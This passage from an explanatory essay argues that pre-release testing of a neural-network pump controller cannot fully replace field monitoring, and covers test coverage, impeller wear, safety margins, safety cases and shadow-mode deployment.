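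For the quadrotor, the final region was 224 times as large as the first. The region has twelve dimensions, so if that figure refers to volume, the final region was only about 1.57 times as long in each. The extra size still mattered. Curcio and colleagues ran quadrotor networks from both stages in a more detailed simulator, and the final-stage networks completed the course, while none from the first stage did, even though they had passed verification for the small region.

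The program can enlarge only the positions, speeds and tilts that the engineers put into the simulator, so its tests would never show that sand gets into the pump. The pump company's tests likewise missed the fault at low water because nobody had included low wells.

A condition can also be on the list but have too little weight in the test. Suppose low wells make up 1 per cent of the test scenarios and the network fails in 1 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 per cent, so it has an even chance of passing all 6,905 runs. In a dry August, when half the wells are low, the rate rises to 0.5 per cent, five times the certified limit, although the certificate is correct for the mix of conditions in the test. The company can prevent this by testing each band of conditions separately. With 20 bands it needs 138,100 runs, which take little computing in simulation, and the network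 would almost certainly fail at least one run in the low-water band.

The company could also build its list from field records. The logs that technicians copied from earlier models show how low wells fall and how fast farmers close their valves. Such a list is much better than guesswork, but it is also a reason to monitor, because the tests of the next controller depend on records from the last one.

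### Worn impellers and new uses

The fourth premise is the weakest, because conditions change after the sale. As an impeller wears, the pump produces less pressure at the same speed. If the pressure drops by a fifth, the motor has to run about 12 per cent faster to restore it, because pressure grows with the square of speed. A network trained on impellers that had lost no more than a tenth then receives combinations of pressure, flow and motor current that never occurred in the simulator. It may still work well, but the tests are no evidence either way. New hardware can also behave in ways its makers did not expect, as the reaction wheels of the satellite InnoCube did in orbit.

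Owners also find new uses for a machine. Suppose a farmer sells the pump to a fish farm, which uses it to bring fresh water to its tanks. Every reading may stay within the tested range, but a stopped motor is no longer a safe state, because the fish will suffocate. The pump's sensors cannot detect the change of use, and testing the controller could not have covered it.

Even slow changes add up across a fleet. If 5 per cent of the remaining pumps leave the tested conditions each year, about 2,260 of the 10,000 will be outside them after five years. A company that collects no data from the field cannot tell how many pumps this has happened to, or on which farms.

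Supporters of testing have three good replies. The first is that the maker can narrow the operating conditions and have the device enforce them. If the pump stores the tested range of each reading, it can use the network only within those ranges and switch to the backup controller otherwise. The fourth premise then becomes a rule that the pump applies, at least for everything it can measure. The drawback is that a pump with an unusually deep well may run on its backup all summer.

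Safety margins work without a switch. The company could train and verify the network for impellers that have lost 40 per cent of their pressure, and tell technicians to replace them at 20 per cent. Curcio and colleagues added a similar margin by disturbing the sensor readings and motor commands during training. In the fan's wind, their network flew more smoothly and with smaller errors than one trained without disturbances, but took longer to finish the course. Margins usually reduce performance somewhat, and they protect only against worse cases of a known problem, such as heavier wear, and not against new problems.

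Scheduled replacement keeps the machine close to the state in which the maker tested it. Suppose impellers leave the tested range after four years on average, with a standard deviation of one year. If technicians replace every impeller after two years, only about 2.3 per cent, or 230 pumps, leave the range before the replacement. At wells with sandy water, however, impellers may last only two years on average, and half of those pumps would be out of range before the technician arrives. To set the right interval, the company has to measure the old impellers that technicians bring back, so it still needs data from the field, although it can collect them without a connection.

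Together, the three replies make a strong case that testing can replace monitoring for a device with a short life and a narrow task, such as a sealed pump that runs for one season in clean water. For a machine that different people will use over ten years, they justify reducing the maker's monitoring but not eliminating it.

### The safety case

Engineers have a standard way to set out such an argument. A safety case is a document that argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and links each one to its evidence and its assumptions, often in a diagram format called Goal Structuring Notation. For the pump, part of it could look like this:

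| Claim | Evidence before release | Finding in the field that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of conditions covers the farms | Logs from earlier models, a survey of wells | A water level below the tested range |
| The chip runs the verified network | Comparison of all inputs on the chip | A wrong command for the stored test input |
| Pressure stays below 8 bar in the listed conditions | 6,905 clean runs per band, a proof for the model | A surge while all readings were in range |
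| The impeller stays within the tested wear | Measurements of old impellers | Too little pressure for the motor's speed |

The pump can detect all four findings itself, and for three of them it only has to switch to the backup and light its lamp. A surge within the tested range is different because it means the simulator was wrong, and every other pump with that network may have the same fault. Only the company can act on that, and it has to learn of the surge first.

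In aviation, rail and nuclear energy, operators keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system runs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which compares a safety case for a large AI model with this practice, recommends stating in advance the conditions that would invalidate the case. Otherwise, it warns, even a good case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise proposes continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from deployment can strengthen or overturn a claim.

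Some developers of learned components already do something similar. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike those in training. The review also describes projects in which a change in operating conditions triggers a new safety evaluation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires field data to be recent, authentic and traceable to a software version. The pump's log can meet all three requirements if the pump seals its entries and stores the version with each one, though the most recent data available may be six months old.

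Established safety standards also accept field experience as evidence, although they were written with conventional hardware and software in mind. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists field experience in IEC 61508, prior use in IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, and relevant service experience in DO-254, which covers aircraft electronics. An annex to IEC 61508 states how many failure-free hours existing software needs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, this annex is only informative, and the standard itself acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The AI Act requires the collection of field data for high-risk systems.

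Failure-free hours count as evidence only if somebody would have noticed a failure. In the earlier example, the pump company relies on telephone calls and hears of 1.5 per cent of incidents, so it would need 20 million hours without a confirmed report to support the same claim as 300,000 fully monitored hours without a failure. A maker that receives no information about its sealed devices after selling them can't use their operating hours as evidence, however many years they run.

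*CUBICS* (2026), a framework for estimating how well learned components perform in different situations, notes that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required. In a safety case, engineers combine statistics for selected components with reasoned arguments for the rest. For the pump, the company could give statistics for the network and argue from physics that the relief valve opens at 8 bar whatever the network does. The better that valve and the other simple protections are, the less the safety case depends on the network, and the less the company loses by learning of the network's faults late.

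*CUBICS* also describes shadow mode, in which a learned component runs on the real system without affecting it. A technician could install a new network on the pumps next to the old one, and each pump would run both but use only the old network's commands. Running the new network would take only a small part of each control period. In one month the fleet would gather 7.3 million hours of real readings, and the pumps could count how often the two networks disagreed strongly and at what water level. The company could read the counts only at the next visits, so a release would take at least half a year longer. Shadow mode also doesn't test the new network in the control loop, because its commands never reach the motor. If the network tends to make the pressure swing, this will first happen after the release.
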